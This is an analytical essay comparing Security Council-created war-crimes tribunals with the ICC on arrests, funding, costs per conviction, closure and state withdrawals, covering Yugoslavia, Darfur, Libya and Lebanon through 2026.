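The tribunal indicted 161 people between 1994 and 2004, according to the *List of people indicted in the ICTY*. In 2008 Dawn, a Pakistani newspaper, reported that only four were still at large, including the wartime Bosnian Serb leader, Radovan Karadžić, and his army commander, Ratko Mladić. Serbian authorities arrested Karadžić in July 2008, after almost 13 years on the run by the ICTY's count. They arrested Mladić in May 2011 and the last fugitive, Goran Hadžić, on 20 July 2011, eighteen years after the Council founded the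 tribunal.

Not everyone who was accounted for stood trial. In March 2016, when the tribunal acquitted the Serbian politician Vojislav Šešelj, the JusticeInfo article *Politics and war crimes* counted 80 people convicted, 19 acquitted and four still on trial. The other 58 included people who had died, those whose charges the prosecution had withdrawn, and those whose cases were on appeal or had gone to national courts. Appeals judges later partly reversed Šešelj's acquittal.

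Foreign troops made the first big difference to arrests. Under the Dayton peace agreement of late 1995, a large NATO-led force entered Bosnia. Its soldiers could detain indicted people they came across, but their commanders did not at first send them to look. That changed in July 1997, when British soldiers went after two suspects in Prijedor, the region where Tadić had allegedly committed his crimes. They arrested one and shot the other dead when he resisted. NATO-led troops arrested more suspects over the following years, including some whose indictments the tribunal had kept secret.

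These troops had no such role in Serbia or Croatia, where other governments used money and the prospect of European Union membership to encourage cooperation with the tribunal. The US Congress made some aid to Belgrade conditional on this cooperation, with a deadline of 31 March 2001. Serbian police arrested the former president, Slobodan Milošević, on 1 April. The Serbian government sent him to The Hague on 28 June, the day before foreign donors met to pledge aid to Yugoslavia.

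The EU used the same approach for longer. In March 2005 it postponed membership talks with Croatia because Ante Gotovina, a Croatian general, was still free. The talks opened in October, after the tribunal's prosecutor reported that Croatia was cooperating fully. Spanish police arrested Gotovina in the Canary Islands that December. In May 2006 the EU suspended talks with Serbia on a preliminary agreement because Serbia had not handed over Mladić. In March 2012, less than a year after the last arrests, it made Serbia a candidate for membership.

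Outside pressure could also affect suspects themselves. Biljana Plavšić, a former Bosnian Serb president, surrendered voluntarily. According to a Crimes of War essay, she told the tribunal she did so to stop the Serbian people from bearing the consequences of the conflict any longer.

The timing of these arrests is strong evidence that pressure mattered, but Serbia's government had also changed. Serbs had voted Milošević out of office in 2000, and a government that favoured EU membership took power about two weeks before Karadžić's arrest. Offers of aid or membership work best on a government that wants them. Milošević had been under the same legal duty, and under sanctions for much of the 1990s, but had not handed over the most senior suspects.

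The duty probably still helped. The EU could treat cooperation with the tribunal as compliance with an existing UN obligation, and could use the prosecutor's assessments to judge that cooperation. A government that surrendered a popular general could also tell its voters that it had no choice under international law. But the EU can set its own conditions for membership, so it could have demanded the same arrests without a Chapter VII resolution.

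### Darfur: a duty for Sudan and a request to everyone else

The Security Council referred Darfur to the ICC in Resolution 1593 on 31 March 2005, by eleven votes to none. Algeria, Brazil, China and the United States abstained. Sudan had not joined the Rome Statute, but the Council decided that the Sudanese government and the other parties to the conflict had to cooperate fully with the court. It only urged other states to cooperate, and recognised that states that had not joined the statute had no obligation under it.

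This duty was much narrower than the one in Resolution 827. States outside the ICC had no duty to arrest a visiting Sudanese suspect. ICC members did, but under the Rome Statute rather than the Council's resolution. Security Council Report listed this limit and the funding terms among the problems with both referrals.

The ICC issued arrest warrants for Sudan's president, Omar al-Bashir, on 4 March 2009 and 12 July 2010, accusing him of five crimes against humanity, two war crimes and three counts of genocide. In July 2009 the African Union told its members not to cooperate in arresting him. He then visited several ICC member states, including Chad and Kenya in 2010, Malawi in 2011 and the Democratic Republic of the Congo in 2014, and none arrested him. In June 2015 a South African court ordered the government to keep him in the country while it considered his arrest, but he flew home from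 a military airport.

Governments that hosted al-Bashir relied on the rule that one state may not arrest another's serving head of state. Article 27 of the Rome Statute says that official immunity does not prevent the ICC from trying someone. But Article 98 bars the court from requesting a surrender that would require a state to violate a third state's immunity. It was unclear which article applied to al-Bashir, because Sudan had never joined the treaty.

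Pre-trial judges consistently held that ICC members had to arrest al-Bashir, but the ICC's *Q&A Regarding Appeals Chamber’s 6 May 2019 Judgment in the Jordan Referral* (2019) acknowledged that their reasons varied. In 2011 one panel held that customary law gives a head of state no immunity before an international court. In 2014 another held that the Council had implicitly removed his immunity when it ordered Sudan to cooperate. A government could reasonably complain that the court had not settled on one reason.

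The appeals judges finally considered the question after al-Bashir attended an Arab League summit in Jordan on 29 March 2017. According to the ICC's summary in *Al-Bashir Case* (2019), they held unanimously that Jordan, a member since 2002, had breached its duty to arrest him. They found that customary law recognises no head-of-state immunity before an international court. They also found that Sudan could not invoke immunity to stop Jordan from arresting him for the court, because Resolution 1593 required Sudan to cooperate fully. Kreß's *Preliminary Observations on the ICC Appeals Chamber's Judgment of 6 May 2019* (2019) calls the first line of reasoning the "customary law avenue".

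The Council might have avoided much of this argument by ordering every state to arrest the suspects, as it had for Yugoslavia. Article 103 of the Charter would then have given that order priority over a state's treaty duties towards Sudan, and states would have found it much harder to argue that immunity prevailed. Because the Council had instead addressed its order to Sudan, the judges had to work out how that order affected Jordan.

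Jordan faced no penalty. The pre-trial judges had decided to report it to the Council and to the Assembly of States Parties, the body in which ICC members meet, but a majority of the appeals judges reversed that decision. They found that the lower judges were wrong to conclude that Jordan had not sought to consult the court. According to Northeastern University School of Law's *ICC Reverses Jordan Non-Cooperation Referral for Failure to Arrest Al-Bashir* (2019), they also objected that the lower judges had treated Jordan differently from South Africa, which the lower judges had found in breach but had not reported. Two appeals judges dissented, arguing that a report was a call for action to encourage cooperation, not a punishment.

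Reporting Jordan to the Security Council might not have achieved much. By 2015 the court had sent the Council formal findings of non-compliance on both Darfur and Libya, but Security Council Report found that the Council had not consistently pressed the states concerned to cooperate. The prosecutor told the Council that she was suspending her Darfur investigations and moving her limited resources elsewhere. The Council had resisted pressure to defer the Darfur cases under Article 16, but Security Council Report thought the Council's inaction had in effect deferred them.

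### Darfur after al-Bashir's fall

Sudan's army removed al-Bashir on 11 April 2019, after months of protests and less than a month before the Jordan judgment. His fall could have led to his surrender, as Milošević's had, but *Al-Bashir*, a JusticeInfo article on the judgment, reported that the soldiers holding him said on 12 April that they would not send him abroad. In July 2026, the ICC's deputy prosecutor, Nazhat Shameem Khan, was still asking Sudan to surrender him and two former ministers, Ahmed Haroun and Abdel Raheem Hussein.

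The ICC has convicted one person over Darfur: Ali Muhammad Ali Abd-Al-Rahman, also known as Ali Kushayb, a commander in the Janjaweed militia. He surrendered in 2020 in the Central African Republic, an ICC member. The judges convicted him in late 2025 and sentenced him to 20 years. The United Nations' *Rapid Support Forces Abuses Repeated “Town after Town” in Darfur* reported that this was the court's first conviction in a case the Council had referred. According to allAfrica's *Sudan*, the appeals judges expect to rule on his conviction and sentence in the first half of 2027.

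A new war began in Sudan in April 2023 between the army and the Rapid Support Forces (RSF), a paramilitary group, and the referral also covers crimes in Darfur during this war. Resolution 1593 requires both parties to cooperate with the court. In July 2026 Khan told the Council that Sudan's government had answered most of her office's requests and helped a team work in Port Sudan, while the RSF had not responded at all.

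Sudan has complained that the court is too slow. *Sudan Reaffirms Commitment to Justice and Accountability for War Crimes and Genocide* (2026), a report by the state news agency SUNA, describes the Sudanese representative's objection that the ICC had issued no warrants for the RSF's alleged crimes in El Geneina and El Fasher. This is hard to take as a general commitment to the court while Sudan declines to surrender al-Bashir. The government has helped investigators collect evidence against its enemies, which requires little sacrifice, but has not handed over its own former leaders.

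### Libya

The Libya referral had much broader support. All fifteen Council members voted for Resolution 1970, including China, Russia, the United States and India, none of which belonged to the ICC (UN Security Council, 2011). The Council decided that the Libyan authorities "shall cooperate fully", but again only urged other states to help. The unanimous vote did not lead to more arrests. By March 2026 the court had issued warrants for fourteen people, according to Human Rights Watch's *Libya* (2026), and none had yet stood trial in The Hague.

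The best-known suspect was Saif al-Islam Gaddafi, a son of Libya's former ruler. An armed group in the town of Zintan captured him in 2011, released him in 2017 under an amnesty law and continued to protect him. Gunmen shot him dead in February 2026. The Libyan government could not easily have surrendered him while a militia held him, whereas Serbia was reluctant to look for Mladić.

Osama Elmasry Njeem, who is wanted for murder, torture and rape at Mitiga prison in Tripoli, came closer to facing the court. Italian authorities arrested him in Turin on 19 January 2025, then flew him back to Libya. Italy belongs to the ICC, so its duty to surrender him came from the treaty. In January 2026 the ICC's judges asked the other members to hold Italy to account. A court in Tripoli later sentenced Njeem to seven years and four months, but Arab News' *15 years later, International Criminal Court is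 to open trial over torture* reported in November that the ICC's acting prosecutor, Mame Mandiaye Niang, said Njeem was free and meeting ministers.

Germany did surrender a Libyan suspect, Khaled El Hishri, a former official at the same prison, on 1 December 2025. The ICC's judges confirmed all 17 charges against him in July 2026 and set his trial for 4 May 2027, more than sixteen years after the referral.

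In May 2025 Libya also voluntarily accepted the court's jurisdiction over crimes from 2011 to the end of 2027. Niang praised Libya's growing cooperation, and the government has asked the court to help investigate a suspected terrorist attack, but Libya has still not surrendered any of the suspects. Skai's *Ελλάδα στο Συμβούλιο Ασφαλείας του ΟΗΕ* reported in May 2026 that Greece had told the Council nine public warrants were outstanding. Greece also quoted the prosecutor's finding that cooperation from Libya's attorney general was well below what Resolution 1970 required. The prosecutor's office warned in allAfrica's *Libye* that US sanctions may now delay the investigations further.

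### The referral that Russia and China vetoed

On 22 May 2014 Russia and China vetoed a French draft resolution that would have referred Syria to the ICC. Thirteen Council members voted for it, two more than had supported the Darfur referral. Syria was not an ICC member, so without a referral the court had no jurisdiction over crimes that Syrians committed at home. Security Council Report found that suggestions to refer North Korea and South Sudan had made no progress.

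Vetoes like the one on Syria keep some of the hardest cases out of the record of Council-created courts and referrals. That record therefore probably makes Chapter VII look more useful than it would be if governments tried it on every atrocity.

### Legal duty and outside pressure

The Yugoslavia tribunal and the two referrals all rested on Chapter VII but had different arrest records, so Chapter VII does not guarantee arrests. The tribunal's history shows this better than the comparison with Sudan and Libya. Serbia had the same legal duty in 1996, when Karadžić and Mladić were free, as in 2011, when the last fugitives reached The Hague. Between those years, NATO troops began making arrests, Serbia and Croatia got new governments, and the EU offered both countries a way to join.

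Chapter VII imposed different duties in each case, so the two referrals don't show that the law made no difference. Every UN member had to cooperate with the Yugoslavia tribunal, whereas the Council's orders on Darfur and Libya applied only to those countries' authorities and, in Darfur, the other warring parties. Kushayb and El Hishri both reached The Hague from ICC members, not from the states that the Council had ordered to cooperate. A stronger resolution might have led to al-Bashir's arrest on one of his trips abroad, but South Africa and Jordan did not arrest him even though the ICC's judges had already clearly instructed them to. Mongolia, another ICC member, likewise hosted Vladimir Putin in 2024 without arresting him.

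The cases also differed in many other ways. Bosnia had a peace agreement and a large foreign army, while Sudan is at war and Libya has rival governments and powerful militias. Nobody could offer Sudan anything like EU membership, and the African Union opposed al-Bashir's arrest. Al-Bashir remained president for ten years after his warrant, while Milošević was in power for only about sixteen months after the tribunal announced his indictment in May 1999. Time alone does not seem to explain the results, because more than 21 years have passed since the Darfur referral, three more than the tribunal needed to find all its fugitives.

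The comparison also doesn't show that a tribunal created by the Council is better able to obtain arrests and evidence than the ICC. A separate court for Darfur, created by the Council in 2005, would still have needed al-Bashir's government to surrender him. NATO soldiers and EU negotiators could have helped the ICC in much the same way as they helped the Yugoslavia tribunal if the ICC had existed in 1993 and the Council had referred Yugoslavia to it.

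The case of Charles Taylor, a former president of Liberia, suggests that outside pressure can help bring about an arrest even when states have only a narrow legal duty to cooperate. The Special Court for Sierra Leone, which indicted him, was created by an agreement, so other states had no general duty to cooperate with it. Taylor had taken refuge in Nigeria. In March 2006, after Liberia's new president asked for him and the United States pressed Nigeria to act, Nigerian police arrested him and Nigeria sent him back to Liberia. UN peacekeepers there detained him when he landed, using a Chapter VII power the Council had given them in case he returned. That power made the transfer easier but did not oblige Nigeria to give him up.

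## What the courts cost and who pays

Waiting for suspects is expensive because a court has to keep judges, investigators and guards ready for arrests that may be years away. The Yugoslavia tribunal's last fugitive was arrested eighteen years after the tribunal was created. Every UN member had to help fund the tribunal during that time, whereas only the ICC's member states have to fund that court.

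### Where the money comes from

The Yugoslavia tribunal's statute provided for funding from the regular UN budget. The General Assembly later charged member states half the cost of the Yugoslavia and Rwanda tribunals on the regular scale, which is based mainly on national income, and half on the peacekeeping scale, under which the five permanent members of the Security Council pay more. As a UN member, Rwanda therefore had to contribute to a tribunal it had voted against.

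ICC members contribute to the court's budget under Articles 115 and 117 of the Rome Statute, on a scale adapted from the UN's. Each year the court drafts a budget, a committee of financial experts comments on it, and the Assembly of States Parties adopts the final version, as the Coalition for the ICC's *Budget and Finance* explains.

The Lebanon tribunal had no such membership to fund it. Security Council Resolution 1757 required Lebanon to pay 49% of the costs and left the other 51% to voluntary contributions from other states. The Council had used Chapter VII for this court too, so a binding resolution does not by itself bring UN money.

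States had other ways to fund the court in 1998. Humanitarian Practice Network's *Financing the ICC* (1998), published shortly before the Rome conference, also mentioned charging the states that brought complaints, or taking money from companies, charities and individuals. It warned that the court needed protection from politically biased funders, and that demagogues in national parliaments would find an expensive institution easy to attack.

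### Budgets since 1998

In 1998 the Yugoslavia tribunal had a budget of $64 million and the Rwanda tribunal $65 million. According to the Humanitarian Practice Network, the two together cost far more than all other international courts combined, excluding the European Court of Justice.

The Yugoslavia tribunal's annual budget later more than doubled. ICTY's *The Cost of Justice* lists $286 million for 2010–11, or about $143 million a year. As the tribunal finished its cases, the two-year budget fell to $251 million for 2012–13 and $180 million for 2014–15. Ford (2011), in *How Leadership in International Criminal Law is Shifting from the United States*, put the peak for five international criminal courts together at $560 million, in 2009.

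In 1998, forecasts of the ICC's annual cost ranged from $10 million to $150 million, with $30–60 million the most likely. The court requested €197.5 million for 2026, including €3.6 million for the loan on its building (*Proposed Programme Budget for 2026 of the International Criminal Court*, 2025). The Independent's *What to know about the International Criminal Court* (2025) gave a rounder figure of €195 million, or $227 million. US consumer prices have roughly doubled since 1998, so the most likely forecast would be about $60–120 million today. The 2026 request was about twice the top of that range.

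The Humanitarian Practice Network had expected the court to have quiet periods interrupted by major conflicts. In its 2026 request, the ICC instead listed twelve places where its work needed support, including Ukraine, Sudan, the Philippines and Venezuela. It planned to keep permanent offices in five countries.

Most of the recent growth came after 2020. The approved budget rose only from about €131 million in 2015 to €146 million in 2020. The 2015 figure is inferred from the increase the court sought the following year, as reported in the Coalition for the ICC's *ICC requests 17% budget increase for growing workload*. Several governments, including some of the largest contributors, spent much of that decade pressing for "zero nominal growth", the same sum each year with no allowance for inflation.

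This pressure may have affected which cases the court pursued. Justice Info's *Can 2023 be the booster year for the ICC budget?* quoted an observer who said the prosecutor had partly blamed limited resources for his decision to give lower priority to alleged crimes by US forces and the former government in Afghanistan. He might have had political reasons too, but a tight budget made the decision easier to defend. His office asked for a 26.6% budget increase for 2023.

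States have since agreed to increases, though usually smaller ones than the court wanted. The court requested €200.4 million for 2024 and received €187.1 million, according to the Coalition for the ICC's *What happened at the 23rd session of the Assembly of States Parties?* (2025). The ICC's *Proposed Programme Budget for 2025 of the International Criminal Court* (2024) requested €202.6 million, excluding the building loan. One group of states again wanted zero nominal growth. The ICC Assembly of States Parties' *Resolution of the Assembly of States Parties on the proposed programme budget* (2024) approved €191.9 million, or €195.5 million with the loan. The court then requested an increase of only 1.1% for 2026.

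States had not yet voted on the 2027 budget when their Assembly opened on 30 November 2026, Libnanews' *CPI* (2026) reported. The draft budget set aside more than €1 million to replace American software, according to Kommersant's *МУС потратит €1 млн на замену программного обеспечения из-за санкций США*, which cited the Russian news agency TASS.

### Cost per accused

A common criticism of these courts is that they spend enormous sums on very few people. Testing this requires totals for the same period. Approved budgets through the end of 2015 total about $2.3 billion for the Yugoslavia tribunal, $2 billion for the Rwanda tribunal and $1.6 billion for the ICC. These figures are rounded, not adjusted for inflation, and based on budgets rather than audited spending. They are consistent with Ford's forecast that these three courts and the much smaller ones for Sierra Leone and Cambodia would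 together have cost nearly $6.3 billion by then.

| | Yugoslavia tribunal | Rwanda tribunal | ICC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved budgets to end of 2015 | $2.3bn | $2.0bn | $1.6bn |
| People indicted | 161 | 93 | 32 |
| Cost per person indicted | $14m | $22m | $50m |
| People tried to a verdict | 99 | 76 | 3 |
| Cost per person tried | $23m | $26m | $533m |
| People convicted | 80 | 62 | 2 |
| Cost per person convicted | $29m | $32m | $800m |

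The Yugoslavia tribunal's verdicts were counted in March 2016 and leave out some people with pending appeals, so the table slightly overstates the tribunal's cost per trial and per conviction. The ICC's figures cover only people it had publicly accused of the main crimes in its statute, not those accused of offences such as bribing witnesses.

The ICC is the most expensive of the three courts and the Yugoslavia tribunal the cheapest, whatever the cost is divided by, but the size of the gap depends almost entirely on the divisor. The ICC cost about three and a half times as much as the Yugoslavia tribunal per person indicted, and almost 28 times as much per person convicted. The ICC's main difficulty was getting from an accusation to a verdict, in large part because suspects were missing.

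The cost per conviction also depends on the period measured. By the end of 2015, the ICC had paid for thirteen years of recruitment, offices and investigations, but it did not reach its first verdict until 2012. From 2016 to 2025, its approved budgets totalled about €1.6 billion, and it convicted seven more people of the main crimes, not counting one whose conviction the appeals judges overturned. That is around €230 million per conviction, compared with about €600 million in the earlier period. It is still far more per conviction than either UN tribunal spent, so start-up costs explain only part of the difference.

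A conviction is also a poor unit of output. An acquittal after a fair trial costs as much as a conviction and shows that the court works properly, yet it raises the cost per conviction. The calculation also leaves out trials that national courts hold because the ICC might otherwise step in, and evidence the ICC collects against people who haven't been arrested. By 2025 the ICC had a record number of outstanding arrest warrants.

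Some of the expense comes from the cases themselves. Ford cited a 2006 study by David Wippman that compared international trials with criminal trials in the United States, and accepted that there were arguably good reasons why international trials cost more. Even the simplest international case is complex, the defendants need procedural safeguards, and the courts have to pay for interpreters and translators.

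Comparisons with national courts can also mislead because a national court's budget doesn't usually include police or prisons. The Yugoslavia tribunal (ICTY) paid to send investigators around the world, to run its own detention unit and to protect witnesses, more than 4,000 of whom testified. According to the tribunal, legal aid took about 11% of its yearly budget.

None of this proves that the courts were good value. Ford measured only spending and said that the courts' results would need a separate study. He disagreed with the scholar Cesare Romano, who had suggested that these courts could justify their cost only by ending impunity for war crimes. Ford thought it fairer to ask whether there was less impunity than before. That test is more reasonable, though much harder to quantify.

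### How much of the cost comes from the treaty

The ICC's budget does not support the conclusion, which the table might suggest, that founding a court by treaty makes it more expensive. Excluding the building loan, about 51% of the court's 2026 budget request was for the registry, which runs the court and provides services such as witness protection. Another 33% was for the prosecutor's office and 8% for the judges. Staff costs make up roughly 73% of the ICC's regular budget, according to the *Report of the Committee on Budget and Finance* (2025). Any court that investigated the same crimes in the same places would need most of these staff.

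The International Criminal Court has some extra costs because it has its own membership. It requested €3.4 million for the secretariat of the Assembly of States Parties, €1.2 million for an independent oversight body and €0.9 million for internal audit. A Council-created tribunal can get much of this support from the UN. But the three items make up less than 3% of the court's total request. The €4.8 million for the secretariat of the court's fund for victims results from a decision to award reparations. The Council could also have provided for reparations in a tribunal's statute.

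The difference in workload is much larger. The Council gave the Yugoslavia and Rwanda tribunals one region each and a limited set of events. The ICC has to follow wars on several continents, which brings new languages, security risks and governments to negotiate with. A permanent court created by the Council would have faced the same costs.

Both kinds of court also have trouble budgeting for work they cannot predict. The Humanitarian Practice Network distinguished fixed costs, such as judges and buildings, from variable costs, such as investigations and defence lawyers. The UN set the tribunals' budgets from the previous year's caseload, which left prosecutors short when cases suddenly increased. In 1996 and 1997, governments lent staff and advanced cash, and companies sent computers and forensic equipment. The Network suggested budgeting three to five years ahead, but acknowledged that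 politicians would then attack the court for holding unused money.

The ICC still relies on some help of this kind. In 2025 its Committee on Budget and Finance warned that three trust funds supporting the court's computer systems were running out and that states were lending fewer experts. Members will have to pay for essentials such as software licences through the regular budget instead.

### The largest payers, and the late ones

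The legal basis has a much greater effect on who pays. Ford projected that the United States would be the largest single contributor to international criminal courts from 1993 to 2015, at slightly more than $1 billion. But its share had fallen steadily since 2004, and he expected it to be close to zero by the end of 2015, when he thought only the ICC would remain. He expected European countries to be paying more than 60% by then.

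Japan is the largest contributor to the ICC. In 2023 it paid 15.9% of the budget, followed by Germany with 11.4%, France with 8.5% and the United Kingdom with 8.2%, according to *Japan Top Financial Contributor to International Criminal Court* (2024). These four countries, together with Italy, South Korea and Canada, paid about 60% of the total. Japan's share of the ICC budget is almost twice its share of the UN budget, which was 8% in 2024, because the United States and China, the two largest contributors to the UN, have not joined the ICC.

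A treaty-based court therefore depends heavily on a few rich members. Losing Japan would hurt its finances far more than losing a dozen small states. But those members can also pay quickly when the court needs money. In November 2026 Japan promised to pay its whole 2027 contribution by the end of December, before US sanctions take full effect in April (Reuters, *Japan accelerates ICC funding as US sanctions threaten court*, 2026). The court's president told AP (2026) that the money would help pay salaries.

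Neither route guarantees that states pay on time. Under both the UN Charter and the Rome Statute, a state that owes two years' contributions can lose its vote, but the penalty is slow. In 2004, unpaid contributions led the UN to freeze recruitment at the Yugoslavia tribunal while the tribunal was trying to finish its cases. Unpaid contributions are also a recurring issue at the ICC, whose budget committee reviews the list of states in arrears.

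### Referrals without funding

The Security Council used the authority of the whole UN to refer Darfur and Libya to the ICC, but it left the costs to the court's members and any other states that chose to contribute. In paragraph 7 of Resolution 1593 (Darfur) and paragraph 8 of Resolution 1970 (Libya), the Council recognised that none of the expenses "shall be borne by the United Nations".

The drafters of the Rome Statute had planned something different. Article 115 allows the court to receive UN funds if the General Assembly approves them, "in particular" for the costs of Council referrals. There is also a good argument that the Council lacked the authority to decide the matter, since Article 17 of the UN Charter gives the Assembly control of the budget. The Council wrote "recognizes" rather than "decides", which leaves some room for the Assembly to pay anyway, but the Assembly has never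 done so.

The clause had a political purpose, since without it the United States might well have vetoed the 2005 Darfur referral. The United States opposed the court but was willing to abstain. Its representative, Anne Patterson, told the Council that her government considered the principle extremely important and might withhold funding from organisations that tried to go back on it.

The result was still unfair to the court's members. If the Council had created a new tribunal for Darfur or Libya, the United States would have had to pay roughly a quarter of the tribunal's costs. The Council instead referred both situations to the ICC, so the permanent members outside the court paid nothing for the investigations. The prosecutor had to fit both into a budget that other governments insisted should not grow, and she gave a lack of resources as one reason for suspending the Darfur investigations.

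### The Lebanon tribunal runs out of money

Lebanon's economy collapsed in 2019 and 2020, and its government could no longer cover its 49% share of the costs of the Special Tribunal for Lebanon. The tribunal cut its budget for 2021 by more than a third, to about €34 million. The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, asked the General Assembly for about $25 million to help, and in March 2021 the Assembly approved $15.5 million.

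The Special Tribunal for Lebanon was due to begin a second trial of Salim Ayyash on 16 June 2021, over attacks on three Lebanese politicians in 2004 and 2005. Early that month, the judges cancelled the trial because the tribunal expected to run out of money by the end of July.

The Yugoslavia tribunal's hiring freeze was much less serious, because the UN could still bill every member for that tribunal's costs. The Lebanon tribunal could only ask donors for more money, and the pandemic was straining their budgets. Ayyash was still at large, and the judges had already convicted him in his absence over the Hariri bombing. Governments had little reason to pay for another trial without a defendant in the courtroom, although the victims of the other attacks had waited more than fifteen years for one. The tribunal found enough money to finish the Hariri appeal in 2022, and closed at the end of 2023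 without holding the second trial.

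## How long the courts last: closure by the Council, withdrawal and sanctions at the ICC

The Lebanon tribunal closed because its money ran out, while the Yugoslavia and Rwanda tribunals closed because the Security Council, which had created them, wanted them to finish. Nobody can close the ICC in that way, but its members can leave it or try to amend its treaty, and governments that never joined can make its work harder.

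### How the Council ended its tribunals

By 2002 the United States, the largest contributor to both tribunals, wanted them to have an end date. Pierre-Richard Prosper, its ambassador for war crimes, told Congress in February of that year that they should finish their work by 2007 or 2008. The tribunals drew up a timetable, known as the completion strategy, which the Council unanimously endorsed in Resolution 1503 of August 2003. The Council called on them to finish investigations by the end of 2004, first-instance trials by the end of 2008 and all remaining work in 2010. Seven months later, in Resolution 1534, also adopted unanimously, it asked for a progress report every six months.

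The tribunals had to give up cases to meet these dates. The Yugoslavia tribunal sent 13 of its accused to national courts, ten of them to Bosnia, and the Rwanda tribunal referred eight cases to Rwanda and two to France, according to the Guide to Humanitarian Law. In 1994 the Yugoslavia tribunal had done the reverse, taking Tadić's case from Germany.

In Resolution 1503 the Council also created a separate post of prosecutor for the Rwanda tribunal, citing efficiency. Carla Del Ponte had been prosecutor of both tribunals, and the Council gave the Rwanda post to Hassan Jallow. Del Ponte later said she lost it because she was investigating crimes by Rwanda's own army. The efficiency argument was plausible, since she had been running two large offices on different continents, but the tribunal never charged anyone from that army.

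Both tribunals missed their deadline of the end of 2010. Mladić and Hadžić were still free then, and closing the Yugoslavia tribunal would have rewarded them for hiding. The Council kept extending the judges' terms instead. The Rwanda tribunal closed on 31 December 2015, five years late, and the Yugoslavia tribunal on 31 December 2017, seven years late.

### What remained after the closures

When a court that has imposed life sentences closes, someone still has to decide whether prisoners may be released early, protect witnesses and hear convicts' requests to reopen their cases. The Council therefore created the residual mechanism in Resolution 1966 of 22 December 2010, and the mechanism took over both tribunals' powers and unfinished cases. Fourteen members voted in favour and Russia abstained.

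The Council said the mechanism should be "a small, temporary and efficient structure" that would shrink over time, according to Security Council Report's *June 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026). It has almost no trial work left. Its judges gave their last judgment on the Yugoslav wars in May 2023. Félicien Kabuga, a businessman accused of genocide in Rwanda, died in May 2026, and the judges ended his case four days after the mechanism confirmed his death. But some of the mechanism's duties will last as long as it has prisoners and witnesses to oversee. It was protecting about 3,200 victims and witnesses, according to a UN press release from December 2025.

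Russia told the Council that month that the mechanism's continued existence was absurd when it had a "completely empty judicial basket". That was an exaggeration, because the mechanism's judges had issued nearly 80 decisions and orders in the latest reporting period. But the UN's internal inspectors supported part of the complaint. According to Security Council Report, they found in February 2026 that the mechanism's organisation was no longer fit for purpose, and that without a clear completion plan it might run longer than was justified.

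### Why the default rule mattered in 2026

The Council can give a body a fixed term. The body then lapses unless the Council renews it, so any permanent member can end it by vetoing the renewal. If the Council instead sets no end date, closing the body takes nine votes and no veto, so any permanent member can keep it open by vetoing the closure.

The Council chose a version of the second rule for the residual mechanism. Paragraph 17 of Resolution 1966 gave the mechanism an initial term of four years from July 2012. The Council would review its progress before that term ended and every two years afterwards. After each review, the mechanism would continue for two more years unless the Council decided otherwise.

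The Council normally begins its review of the mechanism with a presidential statement, which needs the agreement of all fifteen members. For the review due by the end of June 2026, the Democratic Republic of the Congo circulated several drafts but gave up when Russia still had reservations. UN News' *Security Council weighs future of UN war crimes mechanism as closure nears* (2026) reported that in the debate on 12 June, members broadly agreed that the mechanism was never meant to be permanent but disagreed about how quickly to close it. The United States wanted "a responsible and expeditious conclusion". According to the Bosnian newspaper Avaz's *Kraj Haga, sloboda za Mladića?*, Russia, with Chinese support, insisted on a closing date in the resolution, and most other members refused.

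Council members were still negotiating when Security Council Report's *Monthly Forecast July 2026* (2026) came out on 1 July. The next day, Russia wrote to the UN that the mechanism had ceased to exist. RIA Novosti (2026), a Russian state news agency, reported that the Russian foreign ministry said the mandate, which the Council had extended for two years in 2024, had expired.

The Secretary-General disagreed, and on 1 July he told the Council that he had reappointed the mechanism's judges and its president, Graciela Gatti Santana. On 28 July nine Council members, including France, the United Kingdom and the United States, sent a joint letter rejecting Russia's analysis. According to the Greek news site Newsbeast (2026), they argued that the Council had reviewed the mechanism, though without reaching agreement, and had not decided to close it, so it continued under paragraph 17. They regretted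 the lack of a resolution but said that the mechanism did not need one.

The nine have the better reading. Russia's strongest argument would be that each new period follows a review, and that the Council has not carried out a review if it has not agreed on a conclusion. But then one member could close the mechanism by refusing to agree, and the words "unless the Council decides otherwise" would mean very little. The confusion is understandable, since even Security Council Report described the talks as being about "renewing the Mechanism's mandate", as if it would otherwise expire.

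By 28 July 2026 the Council had made no decision in the dispute over the mechanism. The mechanism survived because of how diplomats had worded one paragraph in 2010, though it did not survive intact. The Secretary-General could reappoint the judges, but only the Council can appoint the prosecutor, and Serge Brammertz's term in that post had ended on 30 June. The nine governments that signed the letter had enough votes to pass a resolution, but Russia could have vetoed it.

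A veto was enough to end the panel of experts that monitored UN sanctions on Iran. In September 2026 Russia and China vetoed a resolution to extend its mandate, although eleven members voted in favour, according to UNN's *Russia and China ended the UN mandate for independent monitoring of sanctions*. The case is an imperfect example because Russia and China already denied that the sanctions were in force, and the Council had never agreed on the panel's members. The panel on North Korea is a clearer example. Russia vetoed the renewal of its mandate in March 2024, although thirteen members voted in favour, and the panel stopped work a month later.

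The dispute over the mechanism also affects prisoners, because the mechanism's president decides whether people convicted by the Yugoslavia tribunal get early release. In May 2026 she refused to let Mladić go to Serbia for treatment, though she accepted that his condition was critical. Russia has demanded his release. Avaz warned that closure would transfer such decisions to other bodies and could free him and Karadžić. Their release is possible but far from automatic, since the Council would have to decide who would take over the power and on what terms.

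### Leaving the ICC

A member of the ICC can withdraw under Article 127 of the Rome Statute by notifying the UN Secretary-General in writing, and it doesn't have to give reasons. The withdrawal takes effect one year after the Secretary-General receives the notice, unless the state names a later date. The state must still pay what it owed as a member and cooperate with investigations and trials that began before the withdrawal took effect. The court may also continue with any matter it was already considering by then.

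| State | Notice | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| South Africa | 19 October 2016 | Revoked 7 March 2017 |
| Burundi | 27 October 2016 | Left 27 October 2017 |
| Gambia | 10 November 2016 | Revoked 10 February 2017 |
| Philippines | 17 March 2018 | Left 17 March 2019 |
| Hungary | 2 June 2025 | Due 2 June 2026, but apparently still a member |
| Burkina Faso, Chad, Mali, Naoero (Nauru), Niger, Venezuela | Between August 2025 and July 2026 | One year after each notice |
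| Tajikistan | 20 November 2026 | Due 20 November 2027 |

Recent press counts of states leaving the court differ mainly because they were published at different times. In the autumn of 2026 the court's president, Tomoko Akane, told the General Assembly that six states had given notice of withdrawal in the year her report covered and that another had since taken steps to leave (Yeni Şafak's *ICC chief says US sanctions seek to 'obstruct course of justice'*). The seventh was probably Tajikistan, whose parliament approved withdrawal in October and whose government gave notice on 20 November. Human Rights Watch (2026) lists all seven.

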